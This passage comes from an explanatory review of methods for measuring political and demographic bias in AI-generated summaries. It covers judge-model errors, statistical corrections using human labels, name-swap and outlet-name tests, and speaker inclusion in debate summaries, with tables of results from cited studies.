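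A language-model judge follows written instructions and handles context better, but misspellings can still cause errors. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, collected 3,822 answers to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina. They had four judges classify each answer as picking one of the two people or neither, then added typos to about 30% of the words and repeated the test. The typos didn't change the content, so ideally the verdicts would stay the same.

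| Judge | Neutral verdicts that became biased | Biased verdicts that became neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Ryu and colleagues argue that a judge must take in the whole answer to find it neutral, but a single fragment that survives the typos can be enough to find it biased. If a researcher used Llama-3.1-8B to compare misspelled posts with tidy summaries, the model would find bias in some posts only because of the typos, and the researcher would credit the summarizer with removing it. The experiment concerned social stereotypes and artificial typos, so the size of the effect on political slant is unknown. With GPT-5.4, the difference between the two counts could have been due to chance, so a stronger judge may largely avoid the problem.

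Judge models also seem to favor machine-written prose. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine models of up to about 12 billion parameters choose between human and machine summaries of about 100 words each, written for the same articles. The models rarely preferred the human summary, and for all but one of them, the preference for machine summaries grew stronger as the two summaries shared fewer phrases. Some of the machine summaries may have been better, and the models were judging quality rather than slant. Still, the findings are a reason for caution when a model scores both the human baseline and the machine summaries.

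Human raters can more easily recognize that "a joke" is an insult here, but they also respond to style. Ryu and colleagues cite research finding that people's toxicity ratings correlated with markers of African American English, and that classifiers flagged that dialect as offensive up to twice as often. If a summarizer put posts in that dialect into standard English, their toxicity scores could fall even if the content stayed the same. The summarizer would then appear to soften one group's posts more than another's.

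### Random errors that look like neutralization

Random errors cancel in an average over all the texts, but they can mislead researchers who first sort the texts by score. Suppose a scorer labels 1,000 articles and their summaries as leaning or neutral. 600 of the articles are actually neutral and 400 lean, and every summary is faithful. The scorer is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each article and each summary.

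| | Summary scored as leaning | Summary scored as neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article scored as leaning | 330 | 90 | 420 |
| Article scored as neutral | 90 | 490 | 580 |

The 420 articles scored as leaning include 60 that are really neutral. The scorer correctly rates 54 of their summaries as neutral, so those articles appear to have lost a slant they never had. It also misses the slant in 36 summaries of the other 360 articles, so 90 articles in total appear to have lost their slant. This is regression to the mean. A group chosen for its high scores contains some texts that scored high by mistake, and most of those mistakes do not recur at the second scoring.

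Suppose 90 of 420 slanted articles become neutral when summarized, and 90 of 580 neutral articles gain a slant. Reporting these counts only as rates, 21% and 16%, could make the summarizer appear to reduce bias, when the rates differ only because the groups differ in size. McNemar's test compares the counts because they should be equal, apart from chance, if nothing has changed and the scorer makes the same kinds of error on sources and outputs.

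The problem is worse if a study summarizes only articles that scored as slanted, because it can find neutralization but not its opposite. One remedy is to score each article twice, using one score to select articles and the other to calculate the shift.

Some published counts show far more sentiment shifts in one direction than the other. Alessa and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score the sentiment of sources and their summaries. When GPT-3.5-turbo summarized 1,000 product reviews, about 74 went from positive to neutral and 26 from neutral to positive, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

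Uneven counts rule out purely random error, but they do not prove that the summarizer caused the imbalance. In the example of 1,000 articles, suppose the scorer misses 20% of the slant in polished summaries instead of 10%, and is otherwise the same. The counts become 126 and 86, and McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of about 0.006, even though the summarizer has not changed the slant.

Random error in the source scores also lowers the slope of a fitted line, as mentioned earlier. *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on measurement error, gives a formula for the size of the effect:

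*fitted slope = true slope × (variance of true scores) / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)*

If the articles' true slants have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the fraction is 0.16/0.20, or 0.8. A faithful summarizer would then appear to remove a fifth of every slant. In a simulation from Fang and colleagues' guide to text annotation, random error of this kind reduced a true slope of 0.50 to 0.29, while adding a constant to every score did not change the slope. Random error in the output scores, by contrast, scatters the points without flattening the line.

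The intercept can also be wrong. If the articles in this example average −0.3, the faithful summarizer gets an intercept of −0.06, which looks like a lean to the left. This happens because, in a mostly left-leaning collection, articles that score as neutral are on average slightly left of neutral, and so are their summaries. The average signed shift is still zero, so it is a useful check on the fitted line.

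Researchers can estimate the fraction by scoring each source twice and then divide the slope by it, but the errors in the two scorings must be independent. A model run twice on the same article will probably repeat many of its mistakes, which makes the scores look more reliable than they are and the correction too small.

### An accurate scorer can be worse than an inaccurate one

Researchers often defend a scorer by reporting how frequently it agrees with human labels. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show why agreement alone is not enough. They simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug increased the risk of a side effect, with a true effect of 1.0 in a logistic regression. Three simulated annotators then labeled the records.

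| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% without it | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug, 30% without it | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator made the effect look smaller. The second annotator made it look much smaller still, and the third exaggerated it, even though both were right about 94% of the time. Their few errors distorted the result so much because they fell mainly on one side of the comparison. In a study of summaries, the two sides are sources and outputs, or left-leaning and right-leaning articles. A scorer that misses slant mainly in polished text resembles the second annotator.

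Yang and Wang found similar problems in real data. In a trial of a literacy program, human graders' scores had given an effect of 0.44 on pupils' writing. Scores from eight language models gave effects between 0.19 (Olmo-3-7B) and 0.35 (Gemma-3-27B). Gpt-oss-120B's scores correlated best with the human ones, but its effect estimate was not the closest to the human result.

Their second case is closer to political slant. An earlier study, which used crowdsourced labels, had found that Russian state television reports linked Russian officials to good economic news more than to bad. Gpt-oss-20B and Gpt-oss-120B reproduced this finding when they labeled the same reports, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B reversed it. The crowdsourced labels may also be wrong, but a researcher who had used only one of these models could have published either conclusion, depending on the model.

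### Testing whether wording affects the scorer

A direct test is to reword a text without changing its meaning and see whether the judgment changes. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, July 2026) applied this test to four models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, using up to 239 policy statements. The models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The rewrites put statements into the passive, replaced a verb such as "request" with "make a request for", or moved part of the sentence to the front ("What organizers should be able to request is...").

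For Gemma-3-4B, these rewrites typically moved the rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 points between repeated runs of the same prompt. Changing the policy moved it by more than 2 points. The rewrites had smaller effects on the larger model of each family, and "make a request for" had the least effect on all four models. This is indirect evidence about scorers, because the models were giving their own opinions rather than rating the slant of a text. Some rewrites also changed the emphasis, and a good scorer should react to that if emphasis is part of slant.

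Other evidence suggests style matters less for some judgments. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes a test in which 50 genuine celebrity stories were rewritten as hard news to see whether models would stop mistaking them for fakes. The effect was small and inconsistent. GPT-5.2 corrected two of its 11 errors but made seven new ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Researchers therefore need to test their own scorer on their own kind of text. One way is to correct the sources' spelling and punctuation and score them again. Any average change is probably scorer error, since the content is the same.

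Labels can also influence a judge model. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), judges scored identical texts differently depending on the supposed author's name. Claude scored one text about chess 0.77 higher when the label credited a rival model. A judge that is told which text is the original and which is the AI summary might show a similar bias, so it is safer to hide the labels and score the two texts separately.

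*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, combined several such checks. Its main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and a second judge from another developer rescored all the pairs of responses. Both judges also rescored some pairs with the countries' names hidden, and two people rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. The main conclusions held across these checks. This makes an error by only one judge a less likely explanation, but two judges would also agree if both misread formal prose.

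### Correcting the scorer with human labels

Researchers who can afford some human ratings can measure the scorer's error and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that requires no assumptions about how the machine scorer works. For an average shift, it has three steps:

1. The machine scores every pair of source and output.
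2. People score a random sample of the pairs.
3. The researcher takes the average human-minus-machine gap in that sample and adds it to the machine's average for all pairs.

Suppose the machine finds an average shift of −0.10, a lean to the left, over 10,000 pairs. On 200 randomly chosen pairs, people find −0.04 and the machine finds −0.09. The corrected estimate is

*−0.10 + (−0.04 − (−0.09)) = −0.05*

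Half of the apparent lean was scorer error. The correction also gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty. If the standard deviation is 0.40 for the machine's shifts and 0.30 for the gaps, the standard error is √(0.40²/10,000 + 0.30²/200), or about 0.022. The 95% interval runs from −0.09 to −0.01. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 human-rated pairs, so scoring another 10,000 pairs by machine would hardly reduce it.

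The machine scores are still useful. If people's shifts also have a standard deviation of 0.40, the 200 human ratings alone would give −0.04, with an interval from −0.10 to +0.02, which includes zero. But Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that when machine and human scores are only weakly related, the correction can be less precise than the human ratings alone. A later version of the method gives the machine scores less weight in such cases. Very small human samples are also a problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 labeled items, but that is far too few for the example here, where 15 pairs would give a standard error of about 0.08.

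Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) describe a related method, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. With this method, some pairs can have a higher chance of a human rating than others, as long as the researcher knows each pair's chance and none is zero. An auditor could have people rate one in ten of the pairs with large machine-scored shifts and one in a hundred of the rest. Each gap in the first group would then count ten times and each gap in the second a hundred times, so that the sample represents all the pairs. In one of the paper's simulations, with a 90% accurate scorer and no correction, the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

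Both methods depend on how the researcher chooses the human-rated pairs. If raters skip long or confusing articles, the measured gap may not apply to those articles. Song and colleagues also warn against using the same labels to train the scorer and to correct it. The scorer will look more accurate on those pairs than on others, and the confidence interval will be too narrow.

The labeled pairs should also come from the summarizer under study. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether a correction based on one model's answers works for another's. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, Mistral Large scored 0.09 when grading Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions and 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B's. When a judge's accuracy varies this much between models, using the same correction for both could rank them in the wrong order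 with high apparent confidence. Comparing two summarizers therefore requires human ratings for both. By the same reasoning, reporting separate results for left-leaning and right-leaning articles requires human ratings for each group.

Finally, both methods treat the human ratings as the truth, and human raters have slants too. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 classified the political bias of news sources with a slight left-leaning skew compared with people. Such a comparison cannot show whether the model or the people were closer to the truth. A rater's constant slant cancels out when the same person scores both source and output, and a politically mixed panel can offset some of the rest. But if the raters, like the machine, rate formal prose as further right than it is, the correction will leave that error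 in place. In the example, if people rate the outputs 0.03 too far to the right, the true lean is −0.08, and more ratings from the same people would only narrow the interval around −0.05.

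## What happens when only a name changes

Many scoring errors arise because a source and its summary differ in style. A swap test avoids most of them by comparing two outputs. The researcher makes two copies of an article that differ in one detail, such as a politician's name, and has the model summarize both:

*name effect = score of summary with name A − score of summary with name B*

The topic, tone and other facts are the same in both copies, so they can't explain a consistent difference between the summaries. The model also writes both summaries in its own polished prose, so any errors a scorer makes because of that style largely cancel when the summaries are compared.

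### Why unaltered articles are not enough

Summaries of articles about one politician may be more negative than summaries of articles about another because the articles cover different topics. Steen and Markert demonstrated this problem using gender as an example. In their news articles, male words were more common in sports stories and female words in family stories. They wrote a program that ignored gender but kept six sentences from each sports story and one from each family story. Even when measured against the proportions in the sources, it scored 0.14 for bias, worse than the 0.10 of the deliberately sexist program described earlier.

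Researchers changed people's first names, pronouns and titles in 683 articles to make 20 versions of each, then gave them to seven summarizers, including three sizes of Llama 2. The scores for inclusion bias were between 0.00 and 0.04, so a person's apparent gender hardly affected whether the summary mentioned them. When the researchers told the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to focus on women, its score rose to 0.71, which shows that the test could detect a bias.

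A swap test still needs many articles and a scorer that does not react to the swapped detail. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) checked three sentiment classifiers on pairs of source texts that differed only in gender, and dropped one because it gave the male and female versions significantly different scores.

Politicians' names can affect a scorer in the same way. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences and asked seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, to rate the sentiment toward the person named. The models rated left-wing and centrist politicians more positively than right-wing and far-right ones. Most of this difference disappeared with invented names matched for gender, birth year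 and country. If a researcher used one of these models to score a swap test, an apparent lean in the summaries could come entirely from the scorer, unless the names were hidden before scoring.

### Swaps that make an article false

Zhou and Tan swapped the names of Donald Trump and Joe Biden in news articles. One resulting summary describes a 78-year-old Trump who is about to be sworn in as president and who lost his wife and infant daughter in a car accident in 1972. Another attributes a book called "The Art of the Deal" to Biden. If a model was trained on news about both men, its output may change because the swapped text contradicts that news rather than because of which politician is named.

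Steen and Markert found that some summarizers sometimes restored a person's original name from memory after it had been replaced in the article. The people in these old news stories were mostly men, so the restored names made the models seem biased toward inventing men.

Researchers can screen out texts that would no longer make sense after a swap. Elbouanani and colleagues excluded sentences with phrases such as "US President Donald Trump", and Rickman excluded care records that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence. The results then apply only to the remaining texts, which may be less revealing than the excluded ones.

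Even a plausible swap changes several things at once, because a politician's name is associated with a party, an office and a reputation. The test also cannot detect a tendency that affects both versions equally, such as softening all criticism. When the two summaries differ, it does not show which is more faithful.

### Exchanging Trump and Biden

Zhou and Tan (2023) were the first to use the swap test to study political bias in summaries. They used news articles from 2020 and 2021, of which 157,648 mentioned Trump but not Biden and 85,952 mentioned Biden but not Trump. They swapped the two names and also substituted the names of Barack Obama and George W. Bush.

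Zhou and Tan tested four summarizers that predate today's chat models. PreSumm selects whole sentences from an article, while Pegasus, BART and ProphetNet write new ones. For each pair of summaries, they measured the overlap in wording and counted the politician's name, the title "Vice President" and the word "administration". They adjusted the counts for length and compared them with paired *t*-tests.

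The three models that write new sentences named Trump less often than Biden when summarizing the same article with only the name changed. In one example, the summary of the original article reports that Biden signed a memorandum on cybersecurity and warned of war, while the summary of the Trump version doesn't mention the president. These models also named Trump less often than Bush, a fellow Republican, so party alone does not explain the difference. They used "administration" less often with Trump's name, which Zhou and Tan interpret as a more individualistic picture of his presidency. Most of the models associated Biden with "Vice President" even in articles from 2021, when he was president, probably because their knowledge was outdated. The training examples for summarization dated from 2007 to 2015.

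None of these measures has a clear political direction. Leaving out a president's name can spare him blame or deny him credit, and Zhou and Tan decline to call the summaries anti-Trump. Their tables give the direction and statistical significance of each difference but not its size. With 157,648 pairs, a difference of about 2% of a standard deviation would produce a *p*-value below 10⁻²⁰.

Summaries changed most when the article centered on the politician. Words typical of the articles whose summaries changed a lot included "impeachment" for Trump and "infrastructure" for Biden. Summaries of articles about the coronavirus or the police changed less. Zhou and Tan conclude that differences in how a model represents two politicians emerge when one of them is the focus. But swapping the names is also most likely to make those articles false, for example by having Biden impeached, and this could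 also explain the larger changes. Zhou and Tan do not separate the two explanations.

### A swap test that found a lean in one model

Rickman's study of care records avoids much of this problem, because most of what a social worker writes about an older woman could also be true of a man. Rickman made male and female versions of 617 records from a London council and had several models summarize them, including the 2024 models Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. Gemma's summaries of men were more negative than its summaries of women according to both remaining classifiers, and contained more words for physical health problems (15,065 against 14,391).

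Gemma's summary of a man's record listed treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but its summary of the same record for a woman referred to "health complications". The more negative summary could benefit the man, because councils allocate care according to need. A sentiment score therefore shows the direction of a shift but not who benefits from it.

### Nine outlet names on the same article

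In unaltered news articles, such as those in Xia and colleagues' browser audit, the outlet's name, style and choice of subject vary together. In *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, Park and Kim (2025) varied only the name. They used three outlets classed as left-leaning (Associated Press, The Guardian and HuffPost), three as centrist (BBC News, Forbes and CNBC) and three as right-leaning (Fox News Digital, Daily Mail and Breitbart News).

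In the first of two tasks, six main models rated the slant of 4,500 articles as left (−1), center (0) or right (+1). Each model rated every article once without an outlet name and once with each of the nine names. The prediction shift for outlet *o* and article *a* is

*d(o, a) = rating with outlet o − rating with no outlet*

If a model rates an article as centrist without a name and as right-leaning when told it comes from Breitbart, the shift is +1. Park and Kim summarize the shifts with two scores:

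- **Absolute sensitivity (AS)** measures size. It is the average shift, ignoring direction, divided by the maximum possible shift of 2.
- **Agreement coherence (AC)** measures direction. An article earns one point if left-leaning names shift its rating left on average, one if right-leaning names shift it right, and one if centrist names shift it by no more than 0.3. The score is the points earned divided by three.

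They then combine the two into one score, source-induced prediction shift (SIPS):

*SIPS = √[(AS² + AC²) / 2]*

The first six rows below are Park and Kim's results. The last two are calculated for imaginary models, assuming that a third of the articles get each rating when no outlet is named.

| Model | AS (size) | AC (direction) | SIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.439 | 0.605 | 0.529 |
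| Gemma-2-27B | 0.479 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.426 | 0.525 | 0.478 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.468 | 0.482 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.266 | 0.532 | 0.421 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.358 | 0.414 | 0.387 |
| Imaginary: ignores the outlet name | 0 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Imaginary: ignores the article and repeats the outlet's side | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Outlet names shifted GPT-4.1's ratings by about half a step on average (2 × 0.266) and Qwen's by almost nine-tenths of a step. Their direction scores were closer, at 0.532 for GPT-4.1 and 0.605 for Qwen, so GPT-4.1's smaller shifts still tended to match the outlets' reputations. Qwen's scores are close to those of the imaginary model that ignores the article. This does not prove that Qwen ignored it, since different patterns of shifts can produce the same averages.

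Invented outlet names also had an effect, at least on the five models other than GPT-4.1. Names assembled from parts of real ones, such as "BreitWire", moved Qwen's ratings by +0.445 when they sounded right-wing and −0.280 when they sounded left-wing. These names may have had an effect only because they resemble those of real outlets. Wholly invented names, such as "Patriot's Chronicle" and "Progressive Voice", are a cleaner test, and their effects were less even. The right-wing ones moved Qwen's ratings by +0.356 and the left-wing ones by only −0.041. Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern, with −0.018 for right-wing names and −0.210 for left-wing ones.

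SIPS generally rose with model size in the Qwen and Llama families, although GPT-4.1 mini scored higher than the full GPT-4.1. Models trained to follow instructions also scored higher than the versions without that training. Park and Kim report these trends in the combined score, so higher scores could reflect larger shifts, more consistent ones or both. Elbouanani and colleagues likewise found that politicians' names had a stronger effect on larger models.

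It is debatable whether these shifts are a fault. An outlet's name is evidence of an article's slant, and one of Park and Kim's two collections labels articles by outlet. A person asked to guess an article's slant might reasonably use the name too. Using the name is harder to justify in a summary, because the name does not change what the article reports.

### Why the combined score can mislead

SIPS can be high for opposite reasons. In one of Park and Kim's worked examples, a model rates a centrist article as left, center or right to match the named outlet, with small, consistent shifts (AS 0.33, AC 1.00). In another, the model moves an article from left to right whichever outlet is named, so the shifts are as large as possible but unrelated to the outlet's side (AS 1.00, AC 0.33). Both examples have a SIPS of about 0.74.

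The combined score can also be higher for a model whose ratings shifted less. GPT-4.1 has a higher SIPS than Llama-3.3-70B because its shifts, though smaller, were more consistent in direction. A prompt designed to reduce the bias lowered Qwen's SIPS from 0.529 to 0.279, but AS fell only from 0.439 to 0.385. Most of the apparent improvement came from the shifts becoming less consistent in direction, and the outlet name still changed the ratings about as much as before. Park and Kim recommend reporting all three scores.

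AC must be interpreted carefully even on its own. A model whose ratings never change with the outlet name still scores 0.33, because it passes the test for centrist outlets. The score also falls short of 1 for a model that always repeats the outlet's side, because an article already rated left cannot move further left.

### Summaries under different outlet names

The second task is closer to ordinary use. Five models, not including GPT-4.1, summarized 450 articles with and without an outlet name. Park and Kim then used a classifier to find the people and organizations in each summary and judge whether the text treated them positively, negatively or neutrally.

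The largest changes were in Mistral's summaries. Adding an outlet name moved the share of positive mentions up or down by an average of 8.5 percentage points, negative mentions by 15.9 and neutral mentions by 18.2. For Qwen, the figures were 5.5, 11.6 and 12.5.

The changes may also be mostly random error, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.3 and Park and Kim report no comparison between repeated runs. The outlet's political leaning made almost no difference. In Mistral's five-sentence summaries, the share of negative mentions changed by 15.9 points with left-leaning names, 15.8 with right-leaning names and 15.9 with centrist names. Run-to-run variation alone would produce similar changes in all three groups.

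A second classifier scored the political slant of summaries from 0 (left) to 2 (right), which does give a direction.

| Model | Left-leaning names | Centrist names | Right-leaning names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Phi-4 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Only Gemma's scores rise in order from left to right. Three numbers in random order have a one in six chance of doing this, so chance alone would produce the pattern in about one of five models. The samples also seem small. Every average in the paper's version of this table is a multiple of 1/90, which suggests about 90 summaries per cell. If so, Gemma's difference between left-leaning and right-leaning names equals six summaries moving by one category.

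Five human raters compared summaries of ten articles and saw a difference in slant between the versions in 34 of 50 cases. This test also lacked a comparison with repeated summaries under the same name, and some raters placed the summary under a right-leaning outlet's name furthest left. Park and Kim therefore provide strong evidence that outlet names affect ratings but weak evidence of a political lean in summaries.

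### Names can matter before the summary begins

Outlet names may have more influence when a system chooses which articles to use. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) had models such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4 choose one of three articles on each of 3,855 news events. The three came from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, though smaller models often had little preference. Swapping the outlet labels without changing the articles noticeably changed the choices, and models chose right-leaning stories more often when they carried left-leaning or centrist labels. Part of the apparent preference for left-leaning content was therefore a preference for certain publishers.

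More recent models still react to source labels, at least outside news. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on searches for products, hotels and academic papers. Every model chose the same item more often when its label named a source the model had favored in earlier searches.

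## Whose views are included when many voices are summarized

Even a system that has read articles from every side leaves most of what it read out of its summary. Suppose ten councillors debate a new car park, five for it and five against, and a summary accurately reports the views of four supporters and one opponent. Every sentence is correct, but readers will think the plan was popular because the summary leaves out four of the five opponents.

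### Checking a summary one speaker at a time

Cunningham and colleagues looked for inclusion bias in summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches by 708 members of seven party groups. Five models each summarized both the original multilingual transcripts and the official English translations: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

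A common way to grade a summary is to compare the whole summary with the whole source. BERTScore, for example, pairs each word in one text with the word closest in meaning in the other and averages the similarities. The earlier toy debate, in which John, Paul and Ringo disagree about spending on doughnuts, shows what this kind of comparison misses.

| Summary | Whole-text score | Average score per speaker |
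|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo missing | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Faithful paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The whole-text score is higher for the summary with swapped positions than for the accurate paraphrase, because almost all of the right words are still there. The last column comes from the method that Cunningham and colleagues designed to fix this:

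1. Another model, Qwen3, reads the summary without the debate and lists the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributes to one named speaker.
2. BERTScore compares this reconstruction with the speaker's actual speech.
3. The researchers repeat both steps for every speaker and average the scores.

A speaker missing from the summary has an empty reconstruction and so scores zero. If John and Paul score 0.77 each and Ringo scores 0, the average is 0.51.

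Three people checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate. Scores were similar when other models did the first step (correlations of at least 0.74). These checks support the reconstructions, but they don't test BERTScore, which is sensitive to wording. The accurate paraphrase scores only 0.06 more than the summary with swapped positions.

Cunningham and colleagues use BERTScore's recall and precision to separate inclusion bias from misrepresentation. Recall measures how much of the speech appears in the reconstruction, so low recall for one party's members suggests inclusion bias. Precision measures how much of the reconstruction is supported by the speech, so low precision suggests misrepresentation.

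Cunningham and colleagues give speakers missing from a summary a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, since a summary that doesn't mention someone can't misquote them. This can make a party with more missing speakers appear to be quoted more accurately, even when the summary treats the speakers it mentions equally well. Suppose two parties have ten speakers each, and everyone the summary mentions has a precision of 0.7. If the summary leaves out four speakers from the first party and one from the second, the first party's average precision is 0.82 and the second's is 0.73. Averaging precision over only the speakers mentioned would avoid this.

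### Party, speaking order and language

The scores below come from applying the paper's regression coefficients to the first, middle and last speakers in a debate. They are for summaries produced in a single step.

| Model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker | Party result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | Left-of-center parties fared better |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | Left-of-center parties fared better |
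| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | No direction reported |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | Left-of-center parties fared better, but only when the model first summarized each speech separately |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | Too many speakers missing to tell |

The left-of-center advantage was mainly in recall, especially for the Claude models, whose summaries included more of what left-of-center members had said. The evidence that summaries also quoted these members more accurately is weaker, partly because of how the study scores missing speakers.

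Speaking order could produce a party difference by itself. If one party's members usually spoke first and another's usually spoke in the middle, Claude Sonnet 4 would give the first party scores of about 0.46 and the second about 0.17, even if it ignored politics. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate party differences at the same point in a debate, the middle. This removes the problem only if their fitted curve describes the effect of speaking order well. Shuffling the speeches and summarizing them again would be a more direct test, although some replies would then come before the remarks they answer.

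Language is another possible explanation. The models represented speakers less faithfully when their languages had fewer Wikipedia articles, a rough guide to how much text in those languages the models had learned from. This effect was smaller than that of speaking order, but it persisted when the models worked from the official English translations, so their own difficulty with a language can't be the whole explanation. The translations may have lost some content, and BERTScore may be less reliable for these languages because it compared English reconstructions with speeches in the original language. The party analysis adjusts for speaking order but not for language, so a party with many speakers of less common languages could seem to be at a political disadvantage.

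Research on translation suggests that left versus right may not be the most important division. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, had five models translate sentences from 2011 European Parliament speeches between 21 languages. For each of the 420 language pairs, they ranked eight party groups by translation quality, from 0 (worst) to 7 (best). On one quality measure, Llama-3.1-70B's average ranks were 5.81 for the center-right group, 5.47 for the center-left group, 2.40 for members without a group and 0.34 for the far left.

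The large mainstream groups had the best translations on both the left and the right. A speech's topic and original language also affected quality, but party had a separate effect. The ranks don't show how large the differences in quality were, and a model that translates a party's speeches well may leave them out of a summary. Still, these results are a reason to report each party separately instead of combining the far left with the center-left.

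### Uncommon opinions

Summaries may also neglect a view because few people hold it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarized opinions written by Americans. For two questions, about tariffs and how AI had changed people's lives, 1,000 participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. A classifier trained on human ratings scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

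All the models represented self-described minority opinions less well than others. The gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. Randomly chosen groups of similar proportions differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone does not explain the gaps. Opinions with unusual content also scored lower with most models, by an average of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. Most of the people who held these opinions had not described their views as minority views.

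Some of the gap for self-described minorities may come from the classifier. Many of these participants were hesitant ("I'm not sure"), and a vague opinion may score poorly whatever the summary contains. Whether the gaps are unfair is also debatable. A short summary of 1,000 opinions can't include every unusual one, and a proportional standard would give each of them very little space.

A preference for common views would not easily explain the parliamentary results, because the largest group in the Parliament was center-right.

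### News from the left, center and right

The clearest evidence of a lean in the other direction comes from Huang and colleagues, whose 2026 study used a collection of US news called FairNews. It contains 742 articles about 181 events, and each event has at least one article from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The labels come from AllSides, a company that rates the slant of news outlets. They tested 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with five measures:

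| Measure | What it measures | Range of model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralisation | Share of sentences with neither positive nor negative sentiment | 0.36–0.53 |
| Equal Fairness | Gap between the largest and smallest shares of left, center and right sentences | 0.48–0.61 |
| Ratio Fairness | Distance between the mix of political sides in the sources and in the summary | 0.41–0.59 |
| Entity Coverage | Share of the people, places and organizations named in the sources that the summary also names | 0.07–0.10 |
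| Entity Sentiment Similarity | Difference between sources and summary in sentiment toward the two most frequently named entities | 0.28–0.34 |

Higher scores are better for Neutralisation and Entity Coverage, and lower scores are better for the other three. None of the measures shows which political side is favored. For example, an Equal Fairness gap of 0.5 could favor any side.

To find the direction of the slant, Huang and colleagues gave the models equal numbers of left, center and right articles in random order. They expected each group to make up about a third of the output.

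| Model | Left | Center | Right | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.414 | 0.211 | 0.375 | −0.04 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.303 | 0.072 | 0.625 | +0.32 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.268 | 0.180 | 0.553 | +0.29 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.251 | 0.093 | 0.656 | +0.41 |
| Llama-3 1B | 0.307 | 0.199 | 0.495 | +0.19 |
| Llama-3 3B | 0.374 | 0.062 | 0.564 | +0.19 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.392 | 0.068 | 0.540 | +0.15 |
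| Llama-3 70B | 0.382 | 0.053 | 0.564 | +0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.541 | 0.065 | 0.394 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.483 | 0.041 | 0.475 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.440 | 0.082 | 0.478 | +0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.456 | 0.055 | 0.489 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.266 | 0.223 | 0.511 | +0.25 |

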